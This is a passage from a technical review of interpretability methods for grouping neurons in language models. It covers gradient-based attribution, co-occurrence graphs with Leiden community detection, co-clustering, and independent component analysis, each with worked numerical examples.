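The gradient describes only small changes around the current state, so it can miss important neurons. Suppose a neuron with activation 3 suppresses a later neuron whose activation is ReLU(2 − 3), which is zero. A small change to the first neuron leaves the second at zero, so the gradient along this path is zero. Ablating the first neuron, however, would raise the second to 2. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found many misses of this kind where a component feeds into attention that is already strongly concentrated on certain tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that learns its ranking through interventions, and compared it with gradient methods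 on attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The weaker gradient methods agreed with it about the heads but not about the MLP blocks.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to score all attention heads with gradients, flag the unreliable scores and use a more accurate approximation to recalculate only those. Shilov and colleagues instead leave the individual scores as they are and test the finished groups by ablation. This removes groups that only looked important, but it can't recover neurons that the score missed.

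### Five neurons per layer

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They leave out the last two layers because influence there seemed to be spread over too many neurons, even on single prompts. This leaves 150 neurons per prompt, about 0.03% of the neurons in the first 30 layers.

They give no reason for choosing five, but a small number keeps the next step manageable. Keeping five neurons per layer gives 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs, while keeping ten would give 44,850 pairs. A fixed number per layer also ensures that every layer is represented, which suits a search for groups that span layers. Arora and colleagues used a different rule for the question about Dallas and the capital of its state. They kept every neuron, in any layer, whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, and then removed 12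 neurons by hand.

Selecting five neurons from every layer suits some layers badly. It takes five from a layer that contributes almost nothing to the prediction, and only five from a layer in which 30 neurons contribute. The multiplication group has 42 neurons in four layers, so a single prompt can select at most 20 of them. The method can find a group this large only if different prompts select different, overlapping parts of it.

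### A check against known arithmetic neurons

Shilov and colleagues tested the score on neurons with known roles. Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 addition neurons in layer 18, mainly by looking for neurons that write along directions carrying the answer. They also listed the neurons that write the answers to questions about hours, months and weekdays, and nearly all of these neurons are among the 28. For each of the four tasks, Shilov and colleagues ran 256 prompts, averaged each neuron's score over them and took the 40 layer-18 neurons with the highest averages.

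| Task | Known neurons | Known neurons among the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93%) |

Layer 18 has 14,336 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would include, on average, fewer than 0.1 of the 28 addition neurons. The agreement is good evidence for the score, especially because the original search selected neurons by their output weights and didn't use this kind of gradient. The rising percentages don't necessarily mean the score works better for weekdays than for addition, because 15 neurons fit into a list of 40 more easily than 28 do.

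For addition, 23 of the top 40 neurons were not on the known list. Some of these may be mistakes, but the list is probably incomplete. When Feucht and colleagues ablated every neuron in the layer except the 28 listed, the remaining errors were mostly on sums of two large numbers. They suspect their cut-off excluded some neurons needed for these sums.

The check is also easier than the search. It averages over hundreds of prompts known to involve the same task and keeps 40 neurons, while the search ranks neurons separately on each prompt and keeps five per layer. The check is therefore evidence that the score measures importance, but it doesn't show that the full method would find the addition neurons as a group.

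### Eight scores compared

In a separate experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring neurons. For each score, they kept the top five neurons per layer, formed groups of 2 to 128 neurons and measured coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one group passes the causal tests. They used the same tests and the same 852,263 prompts from the three main sources for every score. The table gives coverage for up to 10,000 groups per score, starting with those that add the most prompts.

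| Score | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
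| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| *Shuffled groups* | *2.91%* |

All gradients here are of log probabilities, and every score uses absolute values. The best score covered about 85,000 prompts, compared with about 23,000 for activation alone. The four scores that multiply activation by a gradient covered similar numbers of prompts, and their exact order may not be reliable because there is only one figure for each. Which output is differentiated seems to matter much less than whether the score uses a gradient.

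Scoring neurons by gradient alone does worse because it also selects neurons that could have a large effect but are barely active. If a neuron has a gradient of 5 and an activation of 0.01, removing it changes the log probability by only about 0.05.

Two other results help to explain why activation alone does so badly. Multiplying by the length of the output weights, to account for very active neurons that write little to the residual stream because those weights are small, raises coverage by only 0.02 percentage points. Standardising, which measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron, should correct for neurons that have large activations on nearly every text, but it slightly lowers coverage. Activation doesn't measure whether the later layers use what the neuron writes in a way that changes the prediction.

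### The shuffled groups

The shuffled groups show how much of the coverage depends on putting the right neurons together. Shilov and colleagues took the groups formed with the best score, kept those that had passed the tests on at least one prompt, and randomly swapped neurons in the same layer between them. For example, suppose one group contains neuron 10 of layer 2 and neuron 20 of layer 5, and another contains neuron 30 of layer 2 and neuron 40 of layer 5. Swapping the two layer-2 neurons puts neuron 30 with neuron 20 and neuron 10 with neuron 40. The swaps change which neurons are grouped together, but every group keeps its size and set of layers, and every neuron appears as often as before.

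Shuffled groups are a much harder baseline to beat than random neurons, because every neuron in them has already scored highly on many prompts and belonged to a group that passed the tests. Shilov and colleagues also tested the shuffled groups on prompts chosen with the same gradient scores. Some shuffled groups can pass without the original combination of neurons, because a prompt counts as covered even if the group passes in only one layer. If one neuron accounts for most of what a layer contributes, a group containing it may pass in that layer regardless of its other neurons.

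The shuffled groups reached 2.91%, compared with 9.94% for the original groups. Both used the same neurons, so the difference comes from how the neurons were grouped. The first ten shuffled groups covered less than 0.2% of prompts.

### What this means for methods that use activation alone

Groups formed with each of the three activation-only scores did slightly worse than the shuffled groups. Joint activity was therefore a poor guide to joint influence on the next token, even when the method recorded both at the same position and formed groups in the same way. This doesn't show that grouping by activation is worse than chance, because the neurons in the shuffled groups had already been selected by gradient and filtered by earlier tests.

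The result is a reason for caution about studies such as *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, which group neurons by activation and then describe the groups as functional modules. The comparison didn't test averages over whole texts, so its figures don't apply directly to these methods. Such groups may also be good indicators of a text's topic or style, which the comparison didn't measure, but a claim that a group helps to produce the model's answers needs evidence from interventions.

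Activation can still help find candidates, as it did for Deng and colleagues. But their SAE components were narrower units than neurons, they controlled their prompts closely, and they used ablation to decide which components mattered. For finding neurons that affect predictions in ordinary text, there is little reason to omit the gradient, which is quick to compute.

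## Linking neurons in a graph and dividing it into communities

After scoring, each prompt has a list of 150 important neurons, five from each of the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Neurons that regularly work together should keep appearing on the same lists. To find them, Shilov and colleagues turn ten million lists into a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links. The method has five steps:

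1. Treat every neuron in layers 0 to 29 as a node.
2. For each pair of neurons, count the prompts whose lists include both. This is the pair's co-occurrence count.
3. Compare the count with what chance would produce, given how often each neuron appears.
4. Link the two neurons if the count and its excess over chance are both large enough, and use the excess as the weight of the link.
5. Divide the graph into communities, which are sets of nodes with stronger links to one another than to the rest.

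A link has no direction and shows only that two neurons tend to appear on the same lists.

### Why popular neurons share so many prompts

A list of 150 neurons contains 11,175 pairs, so ten million lists contain about 112 billion co-occurrences. There are about 92 billion possible pairs, so the average is about 1.2 co-occurrences per pair. Pairs of neurons that each appear on many lists have far higher counts. Shilov and colleagues found 17 "always-on" neurons, which appear on the lists of more than 20% of prompts. Two unrelated neurons that each appear on 20% of ten million lists would appear together on about 400,000 of them by chance.

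The same problem affects links between popular and ordinary neurons. The average neuron appears on about 3,500 lists, and by chance it would share about 700 of these with a neuron that appears on 20% of all lists. Suppose two average neurons share 500 lists, when chance would produce only one or two. Their overlap is much stronger evidence of a relationship, but a graph based on raw counts would give this pair the weaker link.

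### Correcting for chance

Suppose neuron A appears on $a$ of $N$ prompts, neuron B appears on $b$, and both appear on $c$. If B's $b$ prompts were chosen at random, each would have a probability of $a/N$ of also being one of A's, so the expected number of shared prompts would be $ab/N$.

The number would vary from one random choice to another. If B's prompts were independent draws, the variance would be $b(a/N)(1-a/N)$. But B can't appear twice on the same list, which reduces the variance by a factor of $(N-b)/(N-1)$. The z-score is the difference between the actual and expected counts, measured in standard deviations:

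$$z = \frac{c - ab/N}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{ab}{N}\left(1-\frac{a}{N}\right)\frac{N-b}{N-1}.$$

Shilov and colleagues describe their z-score as a measure of how unusually high a count is, given the two neurons' frequencies, but they don't give the formula. The formula above fits their description. The table applies it to three invented pairs of neurons on one million prompts.

| How often each neuron appears | Expected shared prompts | Actual shared prompts | Standard deviation | z-score | Actual ÷ expected |
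|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 200 | 320 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.01% and 0.01% | 0.01 | 5 | 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
| 30% and 30% | 90,000 | 92,500 | 210 | 11.9 | 1.03 |

Shilov and colleagues link two neurons if the pair shares at least five prompts and has a z-score of at least 8. All three pairs meet both conditions but are very different.

The rare neurons, at 0.01% each, have by far the highest z-score, but it is based on only five shared prompts. Even one shared prompt would have given them a z-score of 9.9. About 1% of unrelated pairs this rare would share a prompt by chance, so without a minimum count the graph could contain many false links. Only about one such pair in a trillion would share five prompts by chance, assuming the prompts are independent. If all five came from web pages with the same template, they would be closer to one observation than to five.

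The overlap between the neurons at 30% is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is only about 3% larger than chance would produce. With so many shared prompts, even a slight tendency to appear together gives a high z-score. The z-score depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the relationship, so it is not an effect size. With ten million prompts and the same proportions, this pair's z-score would rise from 11.9 to about 38, although the relationship would be no stronger.

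A threshold of 8 is high compared with the 2 or 3 common in statistics. Shilov and colleagues don't explain the choice, but a graph with 92 billion possible links needs a strict threshold. If all the neurons were unrelated and fired often enough for the normal distribution to apply, about 125 million pairs would pass a threshold of 3 by chance, about 26,000 would pass a threshold of 5, and probably none would pass a threshold of 8.

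If we record each neuron as 1 when it appears on a list and 0 when it doesn't, the z-score for two neurons equals the correlation between their records multiplied by $\sqrt{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of prompts. With ten million prompts, the highest possible z-score is about 3,200, and a z-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.0025. The thresholds remove links that could be accidental but keep many that are extremely weak.

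Correcting for frequency also doesn't correct for the type of text. About a quarter of the prompts came from web pages about mathematics. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of a million prompts, always within that quarter, but are otherwise unrelated. They would share about 400 prompts, while the formula gives an expected count of 100, so their z-score would be 30. Calculating the expected count separately for each source would remove this link, but the same problem could arise with narrower topics such as geometry.

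### Scoring a division into communities

Dividing the graph requires a rule for comparing one division with another. Shilov and colleagues use the Constant Potts Model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced. For a graph with weighted links, the score of a division is

$$Q = \sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma\binom{n_c}{2}\right],$$

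where $e_c$ is the total weight of the links inside community $c$, $n_c$ is its number of neurons, and $\binom{n_c}{2}$ is its number of pairs. The resolution $\gamma$ is a cost for every pair placed in the same community. A pair without a link also incurs this cost, so a community raises the score only if the average weight over all its pairs is greater than $\gamma$.

For example, six neurons form 15 pairs. If every pair has a link of weight 300, the total weight is 4,500. At a resolution of 256, putting all six in one community subtracts a penalty of 15 × 256 = 3,840, which gives a score of 660. Leaving them separate gives zero, so the group stays together. At a resolution of 512, the penalty is 7,680 and the score is −3,180. Smaller groups also score below zero, because each pair adds 300 and subtracts 512, so the best division leaves every neuron on its own. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov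 proved that a set of nodes with equal links between all pairs either stays whole or splits into single nodes.

Real groups have uneven links and can break up in stages. Suppose the six neurons instead form two trios, with links of weight 600 inside each trio and 100 between them. The total weight is still 4,500, but the result is different.

| Resolution | All links 300 | 600 within trios, 100 between |
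|---|---|---|
| 64 | One group of six | One group of six |
| 256 | One group of six | Two trios |
| 512 | Six single neurons | Two trios |
| 1,024 | Six single neurons | Six single neurons |

These results depend on the scale of the weights. Shilov and colleagues use the z-score itself as the weight and mention no rescaling. With ten million prompts, a resolution of 256 then corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.08, and a resolution of 1,024 to about 0.32. With one million prompts, no z-score could exceed 1,000, so a resolution of 1,024 would separate every neuron. The resolution therefore needs to be adjusted when the number of prompts changes.

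Modularity, an older and more common score, is less suitable for finding small groups in a large graph. It compares the number of links inside a community with the number expected from how well connected its nodes are in the graph as a whole. Two small communities can therefore merge just because the rest of the graph has grown. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov illustrate this with a ring of tightly linked sets of nodes, each joined to the next by a single link. With five nodes in each set, modularity in its standard form starts to merge neighbouring sets once the ring has more than 22 of them. Under the Constant Potts Model, whether two sets merge depends on their own links and the resolution, but not on the length of the ring.

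### How the Leiden algorithm searches

There are 203 ways to divide six neurons into communities, and a graph of hundreds of thousands of neurons has far too many possible divisions to check. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) introduced the Leiden algorithm, which searches for a good division by repeating three steps.

In the first step, each neuron begins as its own community, and the algorithm moves neurons one at a time to whichever community increases the score most. If every pair of the six neurons has a link of 300 and the resolution is 256, each pair placed together adds 300 − 256 = 44 to the score. The second neuron to join adds 44, the third adds 88 because it has links to two members, and so on until all six are together and the score is 660.

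The last step combines each group of nodes into a single node so that later moves can shift whole groups. The two trios show why this is necessary. At a resolution of 64, the best division has all six neurons together, but moving one neuron to the other trio would make the division worse, since it would lose 1,072 from its old links and gain only 108 from its new ones. Merging the two trios adds 324.

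The Louvain algorithm, Leiden's predecessor, has only these two steps. Its weakness is that a node can leave a community it was holding together. Suppose two sets of neurons are in the same community only because both link to neuron B. If B moves to another community, moving any one of the remaining neurons away from its immediate neighbours may make the division worse. The two sets then stay in one community with no link between them, and once Louvain combines them into a single node, it can't separate them again. In experiments by Traag, Waltman and van Eck, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected.

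Leiden adds a refinement step between moving nodes and combining them. Within each community, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those that are well connected. This may split a community into several parts. Each part becomes a separate node in the next round, so later moves can place the parts in different communities. The refinement step guarantees that every final community is connected. However, two neurons in a community may still have no direct link, and the division may not have the highest possible score.

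The algorithm visits nodes in random order. During refinement, it also chooses at random among the merges that would raise the score, favouring those that raise it more. Two runs on the same graph can therefore produce different groups, so it is sensible to run the algorithm several times and check which groups recur.

### Choosing the resolution

No single resolution suits every group. One reason is that the z-score of two neurons is limited when one appears much more often than the other. Suppose neuron A appears on 1% of ten million prompts and neuron B on 0.01%, always with A. They share 1,000 prompts when chance would produce 10, but their z-score is only 315, about a tenth of the maximum. On their own, the two neurons would stay together at a resolution of 256 but separate at 512, even though B never appears without A.

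Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues studied an earlier type of Potts model in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (2008). They concluded that a single global criterion seems unable to find all communities when their sizes vary widely, and they knew of no principle for choosing the right resolution in advance. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried 14 resolutions, each double the last, from 0.25 to 2,048. They measured coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one group passes the causal tests, using about 8.9 million prompts that were not used to build the graph. They then compared all 16,384 possible combinations of resolutions, and the table shows the best ones.

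| Resolutions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.13% |
| 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.28% |
| All fourteen | 10.37% |

The main experiment uses the six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 and pools their groups. These six achieve 99.1% of the coverage of all fourteen. Shilov and colleagues chose and evaluated them on the same held-out prompts, which could have inflated the result. But when they repeated the selection using only the prompts used to build the graph, they got the same six.

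Pooling nearly doubles coverage compared with the best single resolution. Much of this gain probably comes from groups with different link strengths. Some may come from having more groups to test, since even groups of shuffled neurons sometimes pass. The shuffled baseline used pooled groups, so it doesn't show how much coverage each added resolution gained by chance.

Very low resolutions contributed little. All links in the graph have a weight of at least 8, so a resolution of 4 allows large, loosely connected communities to form. Shilov and colleagues discard communities with more than 128 neurons across all layers, which probably removes many of these large communities. They acknowledge that this limit is arbitrary. A typical community that passes the tests has fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, but some extend over about 15 layers. At a resolution of 256 alone, 5,281 communities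 passed the tests on at least ten held-out prompts.

They also remove the 17 always-on neurons, but only after dividing the graph, so an always-on neuron could still bring together neurons that have little else in common. This is more likely at low resolutions. If an average neuron never appears without a particular always-on neuron, their z-score would be at most about 118, which is enough to justify the link at resolutions of 32 or 64 but not at 128 or above. Removing the always-on neurons before the division would avoid the problem, and comparing the two versions would show whether it matters.

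### Earlier graphs of neurons

Researchers used graphs of this kind for image classifiers before applying them to language models on a large scale. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) built a "co-activation graph". They ran test images through a network and measured the Spearman correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons, including the output neurons for the classes. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it doesn't assume a linear relationship. They kept only links with a correlation above 0.3, a cut-off they chose by trial, and noted that the cut-off affects the results.

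For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 links, about 2% of all possible pairs. Louvain divided it into three communities. One contained the classes deer, dog and horse, another contained frog, bird and cat, and a third contained the four vehicle classes. Ten runs gave the same result. Changing the resolution merged the two animal communities. (Their resolution setting works in the opposite direction from the one in the Constant Potts Model, so higher values give fewer communities.)

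Horta and colleagues also removed neurons from the network one after another. Accuracy fell sooner when they started with the neurons most central to the graph, as measured by PageRank, than when they started with the least central. This suggests that the graph contains some information about which neurons matter. But they didn't remove whole communities, so the experiment doesn't show that a community works as a unit.

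Other researchers divided networks using only the weights between neurons. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, linked neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them. They then used spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph. To measure how well the groups $X_1,\ldots,X_k$ were separated, they used the normalised cut:

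$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of links from group $i$ to the rest of the network, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the link weights of the group's neurons, so each term is the share of a group's link weight that goes outside the group. With 12 groups, small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of an average group's link weight went outside it. Most of these networks scored lower after training.

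A low score might only reflect a few very large weights, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and divided the shuffled networks in the same way. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, were often easier to divide than all 50 of their shuffled versions. Six large networks trained on ImageNet photographs were easier to divide than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Results for mid-sized image networks were weaker. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study with a similar method, five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 were harder to divide than all of their shuffled versions.

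Filan and colleagues suspected that separate groups arise when parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of images placed side by side. In one version, both images showed the same digit, which was the answer. In the other, the network had to add two unrelated digits and give the last digit of the sum, so it could benefit from processing each image separately. As expected, the networks that had to add were easier to divide relative to their shuffled versions.

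Strong connections within a group of neurons don't show that the group has a function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for one by removing groups of neurons from image classifiers. They clustered graphs built from either weights or correlations between activations, then split each cluster by layer. They compared the drop in performance from removing each part with the drop from removing 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer.

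The groups Hod and colleagues found were unusually important more often than chance would explain, but on average they weren't always more important than random groups. This can happen if a few groups matter a great deal and most matter no more than random ones. Hod and colleagues therefore report statistical significance separately from average effect, and the same distinction applies to z-scores between neurons. They tested one layer at a time, so their results don't show whether neurons in different layers worked together.

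An informal project in 2022 applied a similar approach to GPT-2. It linked neurons that were important for the same tokens and divided the graph with Louvain, but only within single layers.

### Neurons with more than one role

Louvain and Leiden assign every node to exactly one community. Horta and colleagues noticed a likely problem with this in a network trained to recognise clothing. Louvain put the class "bag" with sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, but in their drawing of the graph, "bag" was close to the community of shirts and coats, so they suggested that it probably belonged to both communities.

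The restriction is more serious for neurons in language models, which often have several roles. Suppose neuron B fires with neuron A on one kind of prompt and with neuron C on another. The A–B link has weight 620, the B–C link has weight 600, and A and C are not linked.

| Division | Score at resolution 256 | Score at resolution 512 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 452 | −316 |
| A and B together, C alone | 364 | 108 |
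| B and C together, A alone | 344 | 88 |
| All separate | 0 | 0 |

At a resolution of 256, the best division puts all three neurons in one group, although A and C don't work together. At 512, it groups A with B and leaves C alone. Pooling the groups from both resolutions gives overlapping groups, but none that contains only B and C.

Something similar could happen to the arithmetic neurons in layer 18, many of which serve several tasks. If each task also relies on neurons of its own, a single division can group a shared neuron with only one task's own neurons. The other groups would then lack a neuron their tasks depend on and might fail the causal tests, even though the model uses a small set of neurons for each task.

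A group that is too broad can also lead someone to describe two separate behaviours as one. The group of A, B and C might pass on both kinds of prompt, because A may do little when B works with C, and C may do little when B works with A. Someone might then look for one function behind all those prompts. Shilov and colleagues recognise that the restriction may not match how the model is organised, and suggest allowing communities to overlap.

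## Grouping by matrix factorisation and co-clustering

A co-occurrence graph can record that two neurons were both active on 500 inputs, but not which inputs those were. Matrix methods keep this information by starting from a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. They look for patterns in the rows and columns together, so each group comes with the inputs on which it is active. This makes the group easier to describe.

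Co-clustering sorts the rows and columns into matching blocks. Independent component analysis and nonnegative factorisation instead treat each column as a weighted sum of a few patterns. A neuron can therefore belong to several groups, which Leiden communities don't allow.

### Sorting neurons and texts together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, co-cluster texts and the hidden MLP neurons of all layers. Their method, ULCMOD, assigns every neuron and every text to exactly one "function module". It uses a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. They fill each entry with the neuron's absolute activation, averaged over all the text's tokens, and then standardise each row. An entry therefore measures how far the neuron's average on that text is above or below its usual level.

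The score of a division into $K$ modules is the product of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \xi\,B, \qquad \xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{u\in U_k,\,s\in S_k} A_{u,s}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

Here $U_k$ is the set of neurons in module $k$, $S_k$ is its set of texts, and $A_{u,s}$ is the table entry for neuron $u$ and text $s$. The first part, $\xi$, is the average entry over all neuron-text pairs in the same module. According to Yu and colleagues, maximising this average alone can produce one very large module and many tiny ones. They therefore multiply it by the balance score $B$, the harmonic mean of the module sizes. A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts.

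If four neurons and four texts are divided into two modules with two neurons and two texts each, both modules have size 4 and the balance score is 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4. If one module has three neurons and three texts and the other has one of each, the sizes are 9 and 1 and the score is 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. The uneven division is therefore chosen only if its average activation is more than 2.2 times as high.

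This can give the wrong answer. Suppose neurons 1 to 3 are equally active on texts 1 to 3 and inactive on text 4, while neuron 4 is active only on text 4. After standardising, the first three neurons have values of 0.58 on texts 1 to 3 and −1.73 on text 4. Neuron 4 has values of −0.58 on texts 1 to 3 and 1.73 on text 4.

| Division | Average entry | Balance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1–3 with texts 1–3, neuron 4 with text 4 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
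| Neurons 1–3 with texts 1–2, neuron 4 with texts 3–4 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Neurons 1–2 with texts 1–2, neurons 3–4 with texts 3–4 | 0.29 | 4 | 1.15 |

The first division matches the activity exactly, but the second scores higher, even though it groups text 3 with a neuron that is inactive on that text.

The balance score also strongly influenced the real modules. Yu and colleagues used 7,000 texts to find modules in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of 18,944 hidden neurons each. With 15 modules, the highest possible balance score is 16.5 million, reached when all the modules are the same size. Theirs scored 15.9 million, so they must have been almost equal, with about 35,000 neurons each. The functions of a language model are unlikely to all need the same number of neurons, so the sizes probably reflect the scoring rule more than the model.

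To search for a good division, Yu and colleagues use an algorithm called IterD (iterative decoupling):

1. Start from a rough division, for example one found by k-means, a standard clustering method.
2. Keep the texts where they are and go through the neurons, moving each to whichever module gives the highest score.
3. Keep the neurons where they are and do the same for the texts.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing moves.

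No move lowers the score, so the algorithm eventually stops. But it may stop at a division that no single move can improve, even if moving many neurons together would. The result can therefore depend on the starting division.

### What the modules predict

Yu and colleagues tested IterD on the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They took 8,400 instruction texts, 1,200 from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They kept only texts that clearly belonged to one category and set 1,400 aside for testing.

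The first comparison uses the paper's own score. On the 7B model with 15 modules, IterD scored 13.8 million, compared with 7.7 million for the best of the five other clustering methods and 2.0 million for k-means. The other methods don't try to maximise this score, so the result shows that IterD's search works, but not that its modules are more meaningful. Most of IterD's lead over k-means comes from its balance score, which was six times as high, while its average entry was only about 9% higher.

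The second comparison is more informative. For each text, Yu and colleagues averaged the activation within each module, reducing half a million neurons to between 5 and 20 numbers. They trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from these numbers. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on the held-out texts for the 7B model. Mini-batch k-means is a faster version of k-means.

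| Number of modules | IterD | K-means | Mini-batch k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 70.7% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% | 78.4% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.3% | 79.9% |

Guessing would give about 14% accuracy, so the modules carry a lot of information about the kind of text. But plain k-means does almost as well. With 15 modules, IterD classifies 46 more of the 1,400 texts correctly. Yu and colleagues don't compare their modules with random groups of the same size. Neither the article nor its supplement reports an ablation of the score, such as a run without the balance score. IterD's higher accuracy might come from better groups, or just from avoiding tiny modules that waste one of the classifier's few inputs.

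Yu and colleagues named the modules by giving another language model the texts on which each module was most active and asking what those texts had in common. In an example with five modules, it described the five sets of texts as instructions to adopt a persona or perform a set task, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming problems. Two of these labels, short queries and other languages, describe the form of the text rather than what the model being studied has to do with it.

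In the 3B model, neurons in the programming module were most numerous in layer 23, and those in the direct-query module were most numerous in layers 1 and 2. Yu and colleagues conclude that simple functions rely on early layers and complex reasoning on later ones. Text length could also explain the pattern. The first few tokens make up much of the average in a short query, so neurons that respond strongly at the start of any text would seem to specialise in short queries. Measuring every neuron's activation at one fixed position would help distinguish these explanations.

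Yu and colleagues didn't change any neuron's activation, so their results concern only which texts the modules respond to.

### Borrowing a method from brain imaging

Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen across the brain over time. Neuroscientists often analyse these recordings with independent component analysis (ICA), which separates them into networks of regions whose signals rise and fall together. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies ICA to language models, with neurons in place of brain regions and tokens in place of moments in time.

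Their neurons are the entries of the vectors that the MLPs in all layers write to the residual stream, so a network of neurons can extend across the model. The small model GPT-2 has 9,216 of these neurons, and ChatGLM3-6B has 114,688. Unlike an MLP's hidden layer, its output has no preferred axes.

ICA assumes that the table $X$ of outputs is a mixture of independent signals:

$$X = AS.$$

Each row of $S$ is one signal, with a value for every token. The mixing matrix $A$ gives the strength of each signal in each output entry. Both are unknown. ICA estimates them by looking for the combinations of outputs that are least like a normal distribution, because mixtures of independent signals tend to look more like a normal distribution than the signals themselves do. For example, if two independent signals are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average fourth power of each is 1. Their sum,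 divided by √2 to keep the variance at 1, has an average fourth power of 2, which is closer to the value of 3 for a normal distribution with the same variance.

Liu and colleagues use an algorithm called FastICA. It first centres the outputs and combines them into uncorrelated signals $z$ with variance 1. It then starts with a set of weights $w$ and repeatedly replaces them by

$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\!\left[z\,g(w^{\top}z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[g'(w^{\top}z)\right]w,$$

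where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, $g$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh and $g'$ is its slope. After each step it rescales $w$ to length 1. To find further signals, it keeps their weights perpendicular to one another. The last step is to recover $A$ and keep, for each signal, only the entries with large values. Liu and colleagues call such a set of entries a functional network.

This last step favours entries with a high variance, because the signals have a variance of 1 and such entries therefore have high values in $A$. If a few output entries vary much more than the rest, they can pass the threshold in many networks, whatever the text is about. Rescaling the entries to the same variance beforehand would prevent this, but Liu and colleagues don't mention doing so. They found most of the selected entries in the deeper layers and took this as a sign that neurons there are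 more closely connected, but larger outputs in those layers could produce the same pattern.

### How often the networks recur

A functional network is more convincing if it reappears in new texts. Liu and colleagues took 100 texts from each of four sources (news, Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code) and extracted ten template networks from the combined data. They then ran ICA separately on each of another 100 texts and looked for networks that resembled the templates.

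They measured resemblance by intersection over union, the number of entries in both networks divided by the number in at least one. They counted two networks as the same if this figure was above 0.2, because such networks looked reasonably similar to them. This threshold is lenient, since two networks of 30 entries each pass if they share only 11 (11/49 is about 0.22). But two random sets of 30 entries in GPT-2 would share about 0.1 entries on average, so random overlap can't explain many matches.

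Ten templates and four sources give 40 combinations for each model. The table adds up the counts that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Total matches | Combinations with no match | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,716 | 1 of 40 | 208 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 648 | 23 of 40 | 73 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-base | 19 | 34 of 40 | 8 |

The templates recurred often in GPT-2, sometimes in Qwen and almost never in ChatGLM. In Qwen, one template appeared in all four kinds of text, with 55 to 73 matches in each. Another matched 64 networks in code and none elsewhere.

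Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, not that they have fewer stable networks. They suggest that ten components are too few to separate these functions, and that a short text doesn't contain enough tokens to estimate more. This is plausible, and they could test it by using longer texts and more components. But the three models also come from different developers and were trained differently, so size may not be the reason. For ChatGLM, at least, the recurrence test gives almost no evidence of stable networks.

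### Masking the networks

Liu and colleagues also masked the networks, switching off the output entries in them. They first trained GPT-2 to sort news articles into topics, which it did with 86.1% accuracy. Masking one network of 36 entries lowered this to 57.5%, and masking another of only 15 entries lowered it to 67.5%. For six of the ten networks, masking lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. One of these six also had 15 entries, so a network's size doesn't explain its effect.

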